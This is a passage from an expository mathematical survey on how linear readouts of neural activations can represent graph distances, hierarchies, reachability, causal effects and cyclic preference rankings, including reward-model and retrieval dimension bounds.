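The three symptoms form a triangle with squared sides of 2, and the two diseases sit on either side of its centre, at a squared distance of 2 from each other. Each edge between a disease and a symptom has squared length 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. A readout that rounds squared distances to the nearest whole number would still get all ten hop distances right. For plain distances, the same weights and double pyramid give a least distortion of √(7/3), or about 1.53.

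More shared symptoms make the problem worse. If *m* diseases all cause the same *n* symptoms, the least possible distortion is 2 − 1/*m* − 1/*n*. This is always below 2, but the only hop distances in such a graph are 1 and 2, so a distortion close to 2 can make pairs that share an edge almost as far apart as pairs that don't. With a hundred diseases and a hundred symptoms, the best placement has a squared distance of 1.98 between a disease and its symptom and 2 between two diseases.

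### More graphs that fail

No graph with fewer than five nodes fails Schoenberg's test. Obata (2022), in *Primary Non-QE Graphs on Six Vertices*, checked all 112 connected graphs with six nodes and found that 85 have an exact squared-distance embedding. Of the 27 that do not, 24 contain a smaller failing graph with its hop distances unchanged, and the other three contain none. A graph that contains such a piece must also fail, since any exact embedding of the whole would be exact for the piece. A large map of diseases and symptoms in which every edge joins a disease to a symptom therefore fails if two diseases share three symptoms.

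Adding an edge can make a failing graph representable. If we link the two diseases directly, they are one hop apart instead of two, which makes enough room around their midpoint for up to four shared symptoms, but not five.

*K*₂,₃ also describes one cause acting on one effect through three separate intermediates. Skrzypczyk completes the analysis of such graphs for routes of any length. A graph that consists only of three separate routes between two nodes, with lengths *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c*, has an exact squared-distance embedding in only two cases: when *a* = 1, so that one route is a direct edge, and when *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* is 3, 5 or 7.

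The proof uses a test that Peter Winkler published in 1985. The test uses a tree of edges that reaches every node of the graph, with a direction assigned to each edge. The hop distances determine the inner product between any two of these steps, which is always 0, ±½ or ±1, and the graph passes if the matrix of inner products is positive semidefinite. The formula for these inner products gives another proof that *K*₂,₃ fails. The steps from COVID-19 to cough and from COVID-19 to fatigue must each have inner product −1 with the step from flu to fever, so both are its exact opposite. Cough and fatigue would then be at the same point.

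*On quadratic embeddability of bipartite graphs and theta graphs* (2024) shows that the list of minimal failures is infinite, so we cannot check a graph against a finite list of forbidden pieces. A partial test is whether we can reduce the graph to *K*₂,₃ by deleting nodes and edges and merging neighbours. Campbell, Hendrey and colleagues (2025), in *Metric graphs of negative type*, cite a theorem by Gupta, Newman, Rabinovich and Sinclair which implies that a graph that does not reduce to *K*₂,₃ passes for any edge lengths. A graph that reduces to *K*₂,₃ may pass or fail when every edge has length 1, but Campbell and colleagues prove that it always fails once we insert 180 extra nodes along each edge.

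### The worst graphs

The distortion is below 2 in all these examples, but for expanders, which are sparse graphs without bottlenecks, it grows without limit as the graph gets larger.

Suppose each of the *n* nodes has *r* neighbours. The adjacency matrix *A* has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is *r*, and the gap γ between *r* and the second-largest eigenvalue measures how well connected the graph is. In an expander, γ stays above some fixed positive number however large the graph is.

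Now place the nodes anywhere in Euclidean space, and look at one coordinate at a time. Let *x* be the list of the nodes' values for that coordinate, shifted so that they average zero. The squared differences over all edges add up to *x*ᵀ(*rI* − *A*)*x*, where *I* is the identity matrix, and this is at least γ‖*x*‖². The squared differences over all pairs add up to *n*‖*x*‖². Adding the coordinates together gives

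Σ over all pairs ‖*xᵤ* − *xᵥ*‖² ≤ (*n*/γ) Σ over edges ‖*xᵤ* − *xᵥ*‖².

The graph has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of vertices and *nr*/2 edges, so the average squared distance over all pairs is at most about *r*/γ times the average over edges, no matter how large the graph is.

In the graph, however, at most *r*(*r* − 1)^(*k* − 1) nodes are exactly *k* hops from a given node, so most nodes are at least a constant times log *n* hops away, while neighbors are one hop apart. No placement can match both the average over edges and the average over all pairs, so the distortion of squared distances must be at least of order log *n*. The same comparison with squared hop distances shows that the distortion of plain distances is also at least of order log *n*.

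The constants matter at realistic sizes. In a random graph of 82,000 nodes with eight neighbours each, γ is typically about 2.7 and the average hop distance is at least 5.7. The argument then gives lower bounds on distortion of 1.9 for squared distances and 3.3 for plain ones, both well below log *n*.

A more serious problem is that the best placement of an expander is only a constant factor better than one that contains no information about the graph. If we put all the nodes at equal distances from one another, the distortion is the longest hop distance, which for an expander is also of order log *n*. A causal graph with separate modules would avoid this problem, but one with dense links between all its parts might come close to it.

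Expanders are the worst graphs, up to a constant factor. Bourgain proved in 1985 that any distance on *n* points has a Euclidean embedding with plain distortion of order log *n*. Linial, London and Rabinovich (1995) used expanders to show that this bound is the best possible, in *The geometry of graphs and some of its algorithmic applications*. Bourgain's embedding uses random sets of nodes. Some sets include each node with probability 1/2, others with probability 1/4, and so on down to about 1/*n*, with order log *n* sets of each kind. Each set gives one coordinate, a node's hop distance to the nearest member of the set. Two nodes *m* hops apart differ by at most *m* in any coordinate, and Matoušek's proof shows that with enough sets their total difference is large enough to give the log *n* bound.

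### Between the extremes

Bourgain's bound also applies to squared distances, and the link is the ℓ₁ distance. The ℓ₁ distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, like the length of a walk along a street grid. Campbell and colleagues cite Deza and Laurent's book *Geometry of Cuts and Metrics* for the results that any finite set of Euclidean distances can also occur as ℓ₁ distances, and that any ℓ₁ distance is of negative type.

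The second implication holds because an ℓ₁ distance is a sum of cuts. A cut divides the nodes into two groups and adds a fixed amount λ to the distance between any two nodes on different sides. If each cut has its own perpendicular direction, with one group at 0 and the other at √λ, the squared distance between any two nodes equals their ℓ₁ distance. So for any graph, the best distortion under squared distances is no larger than the best under ℓ₁ distances, which is no larger than the best under plain Euclidean distances.

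This is useful for series-parallel graphs, which we build from single edges by joining pieces end to end or side by side between the same two endpoints. They include the diamond, the cycles and *K*₂,ₙ, the graph of two causes with *n* shared effects. A causal graph belongs to this family if its pathways only branch and rejoin in a nested way. *Coarse differentiation and multi-flows in planar graphs* (Lee and Raghavendra, 2008) cites a proof that every series-parallel graph has an ℓ₁ embedding with distortion at most 2, and constructs series-parallel graphs that require distortion arbitrarily close to 2.

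Squared distances therefore also need a distortion of at most 2. But Lee and Raghavendra's lower bound applies only to ℓ₁, and squared distances can achieve lower distortion. *The exact value of $c_1(K_{2,n})$* (Mori, 2026) computes the worst ℓ₁ distortion of *K*₂,ₙ over all choices of edge lengths. For *K*₂,₃ it is 4/3, compared with 7/6 for squared distances when every edge has length 1. The squared-distance formula 2 − 1/*m* − 1/*n* approaches 3/2 for two causes with many effects, so the worst case for series-parallel graphs under squared distances is between 3/2 and 2.

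Distortion has no such fixed limit under plain distances. Consider a graph that starts as a single edge, which becomes a diamond. Each of the diamond's edges then becomes a smaller diamond, and so on for *k* rounds. At each level, the inequality for four points shows that the squared sides of every diamond add up to at least the sum of its squared diagonals. Combining these inequalities across all levels gives a distortion of at least √(*k* + 1). After eight rounds the graph has 43,692 nodes and the distortion is at least 3. For *n* nodes, the bound is of order √(log *n*), and Brinkman, Karagiozova and Lee proved a matching upper bound for all series-parallel graphs.

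### Testing a given graph

Anyone with a particular graph can compute its least distortion instead of relying on these general bounds. The unknowns are the squared distances *zᵢⱼ* and the distortion *D*. The task is to make *D* as small as possible while

*d*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *zᵢⱼ* ≤ *D·d*(*i*, *j*)

for every pair, and while the matrix with entries ½(*z*₀ᵢ + *z*₀ⱼ − *zᵢⱼ*) is positive semidefinite. For plain distances, we replace *d* with *d*² and *D* with *D*². Problems of this type are called semidefinite programs, and Matoušek explains that standard algorithms can solve this one to any accuracy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. By contrast, deciding whether a distance has an exact ℓ₁ embedding is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

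Matoušek also proves that when no placement achieves a given distortion, some inequality between weighted sums of squared distances rules it out. The weights 3 and −2 for *K*₂,₃ produce such an inequality. The program doesn't limit the number of dimensions, but a random projection can reduce them afterwards while adding a little distortion. The size of the graph is a more practical obstacle, because a few hundred nodes already make tens of thousands of pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

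The table compares the best possible distortions in any number of dimensions. For families of graphs, it gives the worst case.

| Structure | Plain distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 |
| Trees with *n* nodes | order √(log log *n*) | 1 |
| Diamond | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |
| Cycle of twelve nodes | 1.55 | 1 |
| All combinations of *m* yes-or-no attributes | √*m* | 1 |
| Two causes with three shared effects | √(7/3) ≈ 1.53 | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 |
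| Series-parallel graphs with *n* nodes | order √(log *n*) | between 3/2 and 2 |
| Expanders with *n* nodes | order log *n* | order log *n* |

### What distance leaves out

Even with a distortion of 1, the activations may not represent a causal graph completely, because hop distances do not show which variables cause which. For example, two diseases that share three symptoms have the same hop distances as one cause that acts on one effect through three intermediates.

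An example with three variables shows why the direction of edges matters. Suppose *A* and *C* are each one hop from *B* and two hops from each other. *A* might cause *B*, which causes *C*; *B* might cause both *A* and *C*; or *A* and *C* might be independent causes of *B*. The distances are the same in all three cases, but changing *A* affects *C* only in the first. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta therefore treat directed relations as a separate problem from preserving distances.

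## Can a linear readout tell which item is above or before another?

Distance is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two items is above or before the other. A readout that does show this has to treat its two inputs differently. It can use a fixed displacement from one item to the other, or apply a different map to each item and take the inner product of the results.

### Fixed displacements

In the version that Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta analyse, every node *u* has a position φ(*u*) and a threshold *t*(*u*), and all nodes share a displacement *z* of length 1. An edge leads from *u* to *v* exactly when

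‖φ(*v*) − φ(*u*) − *z*‖ ≤ *t*(*u*).

No placement can represent a directed cycle of three or more nodes. Suppose an edge leads from *x* to *y* but not back, and write *a* for φ(*y*) − φ(*x*). The edge requires ‖*a* − *z*‖² ≤ *t*(*x*)², and the missing return edge requires ‖*a* + *z*‖² > *t*(*y*)². The two squared lengths differ by 4*z·a*, so

4*z*·(φ(*y*) − φ(*x*)) > *t*(*y*)² − *t*(*x*)².

If we add these inequalities around the cycle, every position and every threshold appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Both sides therefore total zero, which contradicts the strict inequality. When the thresholds are equal, the inequality means that every edge moves forward along *z*, so a path along the edges cannot return to its start. The same proof rules out cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

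Any acyclic graph has a displacement readout. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta number the *n* nodes so that every edge leads from a lower number to a higher one. They start from a known placement in which nodes that share an edge have squared distance 2(Δ − 1) and all other pairs have squared distance 2Δ, where Δ is at most the largest number of neighbours of any node. They add a coordinate that rises by δ = 1/(*n* − 1) from each node to the next, choose *z* to point along it, and set the squared threshold to 2Δ − 1. Pairs without an edge are above the threshold in either order. For pairs with an edge, the squared distance is below the threshold in the forward direction, at most 2(Δ − 1) + (1 − δ)², and above it in the backward direction, at least 2(Δ − 1) + (1 + δ)².

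The direction of an edge therefore depends on a gap of about 2δ, which is 0.00002 for 82,000 nodes. Numbering the nodes by level raises the gap to about 0.1 for a hierarchy with twenty levels. This is still tiny compared with the squared threshold, which is 199 if Δ is 100. A better construction may exist, since finding the smallest dimension for a displacement readout of an acyclic graph is an open problem.

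### Any tree in three dimensions

Ancestry and causal influence pass along paths, so the relation to capture is reachability, which holds from *u* to *v* when a directed path leads from *u* to *v*. An inner-product readout gives each item two vectors, one for its role as the upper item and one for its role as the lower item. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for two vectors with a shopping search, where a search for "kid's sandals" should return the broader keyword "sandals" but not vice versa.

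Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* that three dimensions are enough for any directed tree. Their construction uses a depth-first search, a walk that enters a node, visits everything below it and then leaves. A clock advances by one each time the walk enters or leaves a node. Item A is below item B exactly when the walk enters A after entering B and before leaving B.

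If the walk enters *u* at time *d*(*u*) and leaves it at *f*(*u*), the upper vector of *u* is (*d*(*u*) + *f*(*u*), −1, −*d*(*u*)*f*(*u*)). The lower vector of *v* is (*d*(*v*), *d*(*v*)², 1). Their inner product is

(*f*(*u*) − *d*(*v*))(*d*(*v*) − *d*(*u*)).

Both factors are positive if the walk enters *v* after entering *u* and before leaving *u*. In every other case the product is zero or negative. In the organism tree, the walk enters animal at 2 and leaves it at 7, so animal's upper vector is (9, −1, −14).

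| Item | Enter | Leave | Lower vector | Score against animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 1 | 10 | (1, 1, 1) | −6 |
| animal | 2 | 7 | (2, 4, 1) | 0 |
| bird | 3 | 4 | (3, 9, 1) | 4 |
| fish | 5 | 6 | (5, 25, 1) | 6 |
| plant | 8 | 9 | (8, 64, 1) | −6 |

Bird scores (7 − 3)(3 − 2) = 4 and plant scores (7 − 8)(8 − 2) = −6. The vector (9, −1, −14) is an ordinary linear probe for "kind of animal", and every other category has a probe of the same form. The last coordinate of each lower vector is always 1, so the last entry of each probe only sets a threshold. The other two coordinates place the items on a parabola, and each category consists of the items on one side of a straight line.

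Two dimensions are not always enough. Suppose "organism" has five children, each with one child of its own. With a threshold of zero in the plane, each child's probe is positive on a half-circle of directions, which must contain one grandchild and exclude the other four. The two gaps on either side of that grandchild must therefore total at least 180 degrees. Over five grandchildren, these totals must add up to at least 900 degrees, but the gaps make up one full circle, so counting each gap twice gives only 720.

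Training does not easily produce such compact arrangements. You et al. trained three-dimensional vectors on a tree with four levels and five children per node to retrieve each item and its ancestors. Ordinary training retrieved 66% of the correct answers and did worst on distant ancestors. A second round of training on distant pairs alone raised overall retrieval to 97%. On WordNet, the same method raised retrieval of distant ancestors from 19% to 76%.

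### Sign rank

To find the smallest dimension, we can write reachability as a table with a plus where a path leads from the row's item to the column's item and a minus elsewhere. The sign rank of the table is the smallest rank of any real matrix with those signs. Inner products of *d*-dimensional vectors form a matrix of rank at most *d*, and every matrix of rank *d* can be formed this way, so sign rank is the smallest dimension for a readout with threshold zero. A different threshold lowers this dimension by at most one. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta show that a distance readout with separate maps for the two items needs the same number of dimensions, to within one.

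For some graphs, reachability is easier to represent than undirected distance. A graph linking flu and COVID-19 to three shared symptoms has no exact squared-distance embedding, but its reachability can be represented in one dimension. If both diseases have upper vector 1, all symptoms have lower vector 1, and every other vector is 0, the score is 1 for every (disease, symptom) pair and 0 for every other ordered pair.

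For acyclic graphs in general, however, Gokhale and colleagues prove by counting reachability tables that the dimension must grow in proportion to the number of nodes. They consider graphs with *n*/2 causes and *n*/2 effects, where each cause may or may not have an edge to each effect. No path is longer than one edge, so each of the 2^(*n*²/4) possible graphs has a different reachability table. A *d*-dimensional readout has only 2*dn* adjustable numbers, so it can produce at most 2^(*c·dn* log(*n*/*d*)) sign tables, where *c* is a constant. For the readout to fit every graph, this exponent must be at least *n*²/4, so *d* must be at least a fixed fraction of *n*.

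The fraction is about 1/30, based on a count of sign patterns that Hugh Warren published in 1968. That is 2,700 dimensions for 82,000 nodes, and almost all graphs in this family need at least that many. But their edges have no pattern, whereas most taxonomies and many causal graphs are highly structured.

### Graphs that are nearly trees

Gokhale and colleagues measure closeness to a tree in two ways. The first is the number of cross-edges. We choose edges from the graph that form one or more separate trees and together include every node. An edge is a cross-edge if the chosen trees contain no path from its start to its end. A graph with *k* cross-edges fits in 3 + *k* dimensions, with three for the trees and one for each cross-edge. A cross-edge's coordinate is large in the upper vector of every node that leads to the edge's start, and in the lower vector of every node reachable from its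 end. If a path from one node to another uses the cross-edge, the product of these two coordinates is therefore large enough to outweigh a negative score from the trees.

The other measure is treewidth, which is 1 for trees. If a graph has treewidth *t*, we can delete at most *t* + 1 nodes so that each remaining piece has at most half the remaining nodes, and then do the same within each piece. After each deletion, the construction sorts the pieces into two sides and uses the same coordinates to represent reachability within each side. Two more coordinates give a large negative score to pairs on opposite sides. Each deleted node also gets a coordinate, which works like a cross-edge's coordinate and restores the paths through that node. Each round adds at most *t* + 3 coordinates, and there are order log *n* rounds.

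| Acyclic graphs with *n* nodes | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that some graphs need |
|---|---|---|
| Directed trees | 3 | 3 |
| *k* cross-edges | 3 + *k* | order *k*^(1/4) |
| Treewidth *t* | order *t* log *n* | order *t* / log(*n*/*t*) |
| No restriction | order *n* | order *n* |

The lower bound for cross-edges comes from specific graphs rather than a counting argument. Jürgen Forster proved that the sign rank of an *m* × *m* table of +1s and −1s is at least *m* divided by the table's largest singular value. For a Hadamard table, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, this bound is √*m*. If 4,096 causes and 4,096 effects are linked in such a pattern, a readout needs at least 64 dimensions.

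A graph can have high treewidth but no cross-edges. If each of *n* events in a sequence has an edge to every later event, the treewidth is *n* − 1, the largest possible. But the chain from each event to the next already reaches every later event, so there are no cross-edges and three dimensions are enough.

WordNet's treewidth is at most 37. At forty coordinates per round, the construction would use about 1,100 dimensions for WordNet's 82,000 concepts, but when Gokhale and colleagues ran it, 152 were enough to answer every ancestor question correctly. The Gene Ontology, a classification of gene functions, needed 492 dimensions for only 24,000 terms.

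### Comparing coordinates one at a time

A readout can also determine direction from several comparisons instead of one inner product. It places *x* above *y* if each of *x*'s *T* coordinates is no larger than the corresponding coordinate of *y*. The smallest *T* that works is the order dimension, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined in 1941. *Neural Spacetimes for DAG Representation Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Kratsios and colleagues, 2024) uses this readout in a network that gives each node some coordinates for distance and separate "time" coordinates for direction. The paper proves that such a network can represent the reachability of any acyclic graph with *n* nodes exactly while distorting distances by a factor of order log *n*.

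For a tree, two coordinates are enough. The first is the time the walk enters a node, and the second is minus the time it leaves. Animal is at (2, −7) and bird is at (3, −4). Bird is larger in both coordinates, so animal is above bird. Plant, at (8, −9), has a larger first coordinate than animal but a smaller second one, so neither is above the other. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues also show that two time coordinates are enough for a broad class of orders whose diagrams we can draw without crossings. But David Kelly showed in 1981 that no fixed number of coordinates is enough for all orders with such diagrams.

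Order dimension can be much larger than sign rank. Suppose there are *n* causes and *n* effects, numbered 1 to *n*, and each cause leads to every effect except the one with its own number. If we place the effects around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so an inner-product readout needs only three dimensions. In the coordinate readout, some coordinate must be larger for cause 1 than for effect 1, because cause 1 does not lead to effect 1. That coordinate cannot also be larger for cause 2 than for effect 2. Otherwise, cause 1 would exceed effect 1, which is at least cause 2, and cause 2 would exceed effect 2, which is at least cause 1. But then cause 1 would exceed itself. The same argument applies to any two causes, so each cause needs its own coordinate and the order dimension is at least *n*.

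### How much margin a readout can have

The three-dimensional construction for trees needs very precise numbers. If we rescale the clock to run from −1 to 1, the vectors have lengths between 1 and 2.5, but the scores closest to zero are of order 1/*n*². For the binary tree of depth 16, with 131,071 nodes, that is about 10⁻¹⁰. 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits, so rounding alone could change the answer.

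The edge-vector construction, which represents each item as the sum of the perpendicular edge vectors on its path from the root, has a fixed gap instead. An item scores 1 for a category it belongs to and 0 for any other, however large the tree. An item's length grows with the square root of its depth and reaches 4 in this tree, so after rescaling every item to length 1, members still score at least 0.25 and non-members 0. You et al. use essentially the same construction with random vectors and prove that if no item has more than *s* ancestors, on the order of *s* log *n* dimensions are enough to preserve a fixed gap.

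Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta call a readout δ-robust if the lowest score of a related pair exceeds the highest score of an unrelated pair by at least δ times the largest squared length of any vector. They show that every relation has a readout with some robustness by writing the relation as a matrix, with 1 for related pairs and 0 for the rest, and factoring it into two sets of vectors whose inner products equal its entries. The squared lengths of these vectors are at most the matrix's largest singular value σ, so the readout is at least 1/σ-robust. If the relation is a directed graph in which no node has more than *D* edges in or *D* edges out, σ is at most *D*, so the readout is at least 1/*D*-robust regardless of the graph's size.

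This guarantee can be far too pessimistic for reachability, because the root of a tree is above everything. For the tree of depth 16, the bound on σ from counting ancestors and descendants guarantees a robustness of only 0.0007, but the edge vectors achieve about 0.25 once we scale the upper and lower vectors to similar lengths. Random dense graphs do have low robustness. If each possible edge is present with some fixed probability, the robustness is at most of order log *n* / √*n* in any number of dimensions.

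High robustness also removes the need for precise coordinates. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta prove that a δ-robust inner-product readout can use vectors of zeros and ones with order δ⁻² log *n* coordinates. They left open whether every relation that fits in few dimensions has a robust readout in some larger number. Hamed Hatami, Kaave Hosseini and Shachar Lovett showed in 2020 that some do not, by constructing tables of sign rank 3 whose best margin, in any number of dimensions, shrinks as a power of the table's size. Low sign rank therefore does not guarantee that a noisy network can use a relation, and trees are a favourable case.

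### The dispute over retrieval

The difference between sign rank and margin changed the outcome of a recent debate about search. Many search systems store one vector per document and return the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions these vectors need so that every set of *k* documents out of *n* is exactly what some query returns.

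The first version of their paper bounded the dimension by sign rank. But the sign rank of this table has been known since 1985 to be at most 2*k* + 1, however many documents there are. With unlimited precision, five dimensions are enough to return every possible pair from a billion documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated the margin that this construction guarantees. For pairs from a million documents, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶.

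In the revised version, Weller and colleagues require every vector to have length 1 and the *k* chosen documents to score at least 2γ above all others. The queries for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, because some document scores at least 2γ higher than another for one query and at least 2γ lower for the other. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* possible sets.

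Bangachev and colleagues prove that when *n* is much larger than *k*, the largest margin for all sets of *k* documents is about 1/(2√*k*), or 0.016 for sets of 1,000. At that margin, returning every set of 1,000 documents from ten million takes at least about 2,450 dimensions by this formula. For γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 4,257, slightly more than the largest embeddings in research use, but that margin is impossible in any number of dimensions.

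Bangachev and colleagues also show that the number of dimensions needed for the best margin is *k* log(*n*/*k*), up to a constant factor. More generally, if a table has best margin *m* in unlimited dimensions, order *m*⁻² log *n* dimensions nearly achieve it. The proof uses the fact that a query with margin *m* exists exactly when every weighted average of the document vectors, with the signs of the unwanted ones reversed, has length at least *m*. Simple averages of about *m*⁻² vectors approximate all of these, and there are few enough simple averages for a random projection to preserve their lengths. Applying the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to every query would require more dimensions, because there can be vastly more queries than documents.

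These results also help to interpret a failure that Weller and colleagues found in trained models. In a small version of their test, 46 short texts list things that people like, and 1,000 queries are about who likes a particular thing. The best single-vector model, with 4,096 dimensions, put only 54% of the correct texts in its top two. The models did not fail for lack of dimensions, because 12 were enough when Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without a language model. Even in direct optimisation, the number of dimensions needed depended on the training objective. It rose with the number of documents under Weller and colleagues' objective, but Bangachev and colleagues found that it stayed close to the minimum of five under a sigmoid objective, which treats each query–document pair as a separate yes-or-no question.

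A taxonomy is easier than this search problem because it needs only one set of ancestors per item, not every possible set. If no item has more than *k* ancestors, a margin of about 1/(2√*k*) is possible with on the order of *k* log *n* dimensions. The 152-dimensional WordNet construction doesn't guarantee such a margin. It relies on large coordinates that outweigh all the others, which can leave some scores with a very small relative margin.

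### Causal questions that reachability does not settle

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues use "causal structure" to mean reachability, which is whether a directed path leads from one item to another. In a causal graph, an intervention on smoking can change cancer only if a directed path leads from smoking to cancer. But graphs with the same reachability can imply different effects for other interventions. Suppose that in one graph smoking causes tar deposits, which cause cancer, and that a second graph adds a direct edge from smoking to cancer. Both graphs have the same reachability. In the first graph, an intervention that fixes the amount of tar stops smoking from affecting cancer, and smoking and cancer are independent among people with the same amount of tar. In the second, neither is true in general.

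A network could instead store the direct edges, with robustness of at least 1/*D* if no variable has more than *D* direct causes or *D* direct effects. The edges determine which conditional independences the graph implies, but whether it implies that two variables are independent depends on all the paths between them and on which other variables we hold fixed. An inner product of the two variables' activations does not take into account which variables are held fixed, so a network would need further computation to use that information.

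Reading the sizes of causal effects can take many more dimensions than reading which variables affect which. In a linear causal model, each of the *n* variables is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. If the matrix *W* holds the weights, the total effects are the entries of *I* + *W* + *W*² + …, with one term for each path length. For an acyclic graph this sum equals (*I* − *W*)⁻¹, which is invertible and so has rank *n*. A matrix of inner products between *d*-dimensional vectors has rank at most *d*, so reading every total effect exactly, including each variable's effect of 1 on itself, takes *n* dimensions. This holds even for a chain of causes, where three dimensions are enough to read which variables affect which. Approximate effects may need far fewer than *n*.

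## Which sets of preference rankings fit?

One consistent ranking always fits because it needs only one number per item. If someone ranks 50 films, we can give each film a score that rises with its rank, and a network can store that score along a single direction *w*. The readout is *w·x* for a list of any length.

A preference cycle fits no single direction. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the direction would have to satisfy

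*w·a* > *w·b* > *w·c* > *w·a*,

and *w·a* would exceed itself. A fixed displacement fails too, because it cannot represent any directed cycle.

This affects a common way of training language models, in which a reward model gives each response a score *r* for how much people like it. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that people prefer A to B, which is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Whatever data the reward model learns from, its scores put the responses in a single ranking.

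### Two dimensions are enough for a cycle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the difference between two scores with an antisymmetric inner product. In two dimensions it is

*s*(A, B) = *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁.

Swapping the two items reverses the sign of *s*, so a positive score for A over B means an equally negative score for B over A. For vectors of length 1, *s* is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from *a* to *b*. If we place A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87. The logistic function σ turns this score into a 70% probability of winning, and longer vectors bring that probability closer to 100%.

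This is an inner-product readout in which one map rotates the vector by 90 degrees and the other leaves it unchanged. As with any such readout, each item has its own linear probe, such as one for "preferred to B", but no single direction measures how good an item is. The preferences form a consistent ranking if all the vectors fit within an arc of less than half a turn, since we can then order the items by angle. The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case with vectors (*r*, 1).

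Zhang and colleagues add up the scores from several pairs of coordinates. They prove that this can reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores, and that for an even number of items it needs no more dimensions than there are items. They tested the method on four datasets they built with cycles, such as preferring instruction-following to honesty, honesty to helpfulness, and helpfulness to instruction-following. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons in each dataset correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score, so it can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. If the three comparisons were equally common, its maximum on three of the datasets was 67%, and it came close to that.

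The advantage was smaller on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that is not made up of cyclic preferences. The average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of score to train language models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

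Such a split is useful even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the scores are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. The order is consistent, but the strengths don't fit a single utility, which would make the last score 4. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), Singh and Davidov write any such set of scores as a linear part plus a cyclic part. The linear part comes from utilities of 1, 0 and −1, which give scores of 1, 1 and 2, so a direction fitted to these preferences would order every pair correctly but get all three strengths wrong. The remainder is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 1 each.

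A cycle can also arise when several consistent rankings are combined by majority vote. If three voters rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, apply majority vote to a single chooser. Each item has several utilities, and the chooser picks whichever of two items has the higher value on most of them. They show that three utilities per item are enough to produce cycles of any length and strength.

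### Many judges, one set of items

People rank the same items differently, and so do the personas that a language model can adopt. We call each person or persona that ranks the items a judge, and a collection of rankings a profile. All judges share the same fixed item positions, and we want to know how many dimensions it takes to represent a profile.

In the linear-score model, each judge is a direction *w* and ranks the items by *w·x*. In the ideal-point model, each judge is a point *p* and prefers items nearer to it. For example, a judge who likes a room at 20 °C prefers 22 °C to 15 °C and 15 °C to 30 °C. With one dimension, the linear-score model allows only two rankings, coldest to hottest and the reverse, while the ideal-point model allows many more.

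The two models are nevertheless closely related. The squared distance from a judge at *p* to an item at *x* includes the term ‖*p*‖², which is the same for every item, so the judge ranks items by *p·x* − ‖*x*‖²/2. This is a linear score with one extra coordinate, ‖*x*‖²/2. Conversely, Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre note in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* that a linear score gives the same order as an ideal point placed far enough away in the direction *w*. The number of dimensions needed therefore differs by at most one between the two models.

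### How many dimensions guarantee a fit

In 2007, Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier asked how many dimensions are enough to represent every possible profile of *n* judges ranking *m* items. For the ideal-point model, they found that the smallest sufficient number is at least the smaller of *n* − 1 and *m* − 1, and at most the smaller of *n* and *m* − 1, as Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) report in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*.

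Two constructions prove the upper bound. With *m* − 1 dimensions, we can place the items at equal distances from one another, like the corners of a triangle or tetrahedron. Every ranking then has a point inside the figure that produces it. With *n* dimensions, each judge gets a separate axis, where an item's coordinate is minus the rank that judge gives it. The judge sits far enough out in the positive direction that this coordinate outweighs the others in determining distance.

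The lower bound uses a larger version of the three voters' cycle. There are *m* items around a circle and *m* judges, each of whom starts at a different item and ranks the rest in order around the circle. Suppose this profile fitted in *m* − 2 dimensions. That is too few for *m* points to be independent, so there are weights *cᵢ*, not all zero, with Σ*cᵢ* = 0 and Σ*cᵢxᵢ* = 0. For a judge at *p*, the weighted sum of squared distances is then

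Σ*cᵢ*‖*p* − *xᵢ*‖² = Σ*cᵢ*‖*xᵢ*‖²,

which does not depend on *p*. But the weights total zero, so from some starting item their running total around the circle never falls below zero. The judge who starts there has the positive weights on nearer items and the negative ones on farther items, which makes the sum negative. From another starting item the running total never rises above zero, and that judge's sum is positive. The sums cannot be equal, so the profile does not fit.

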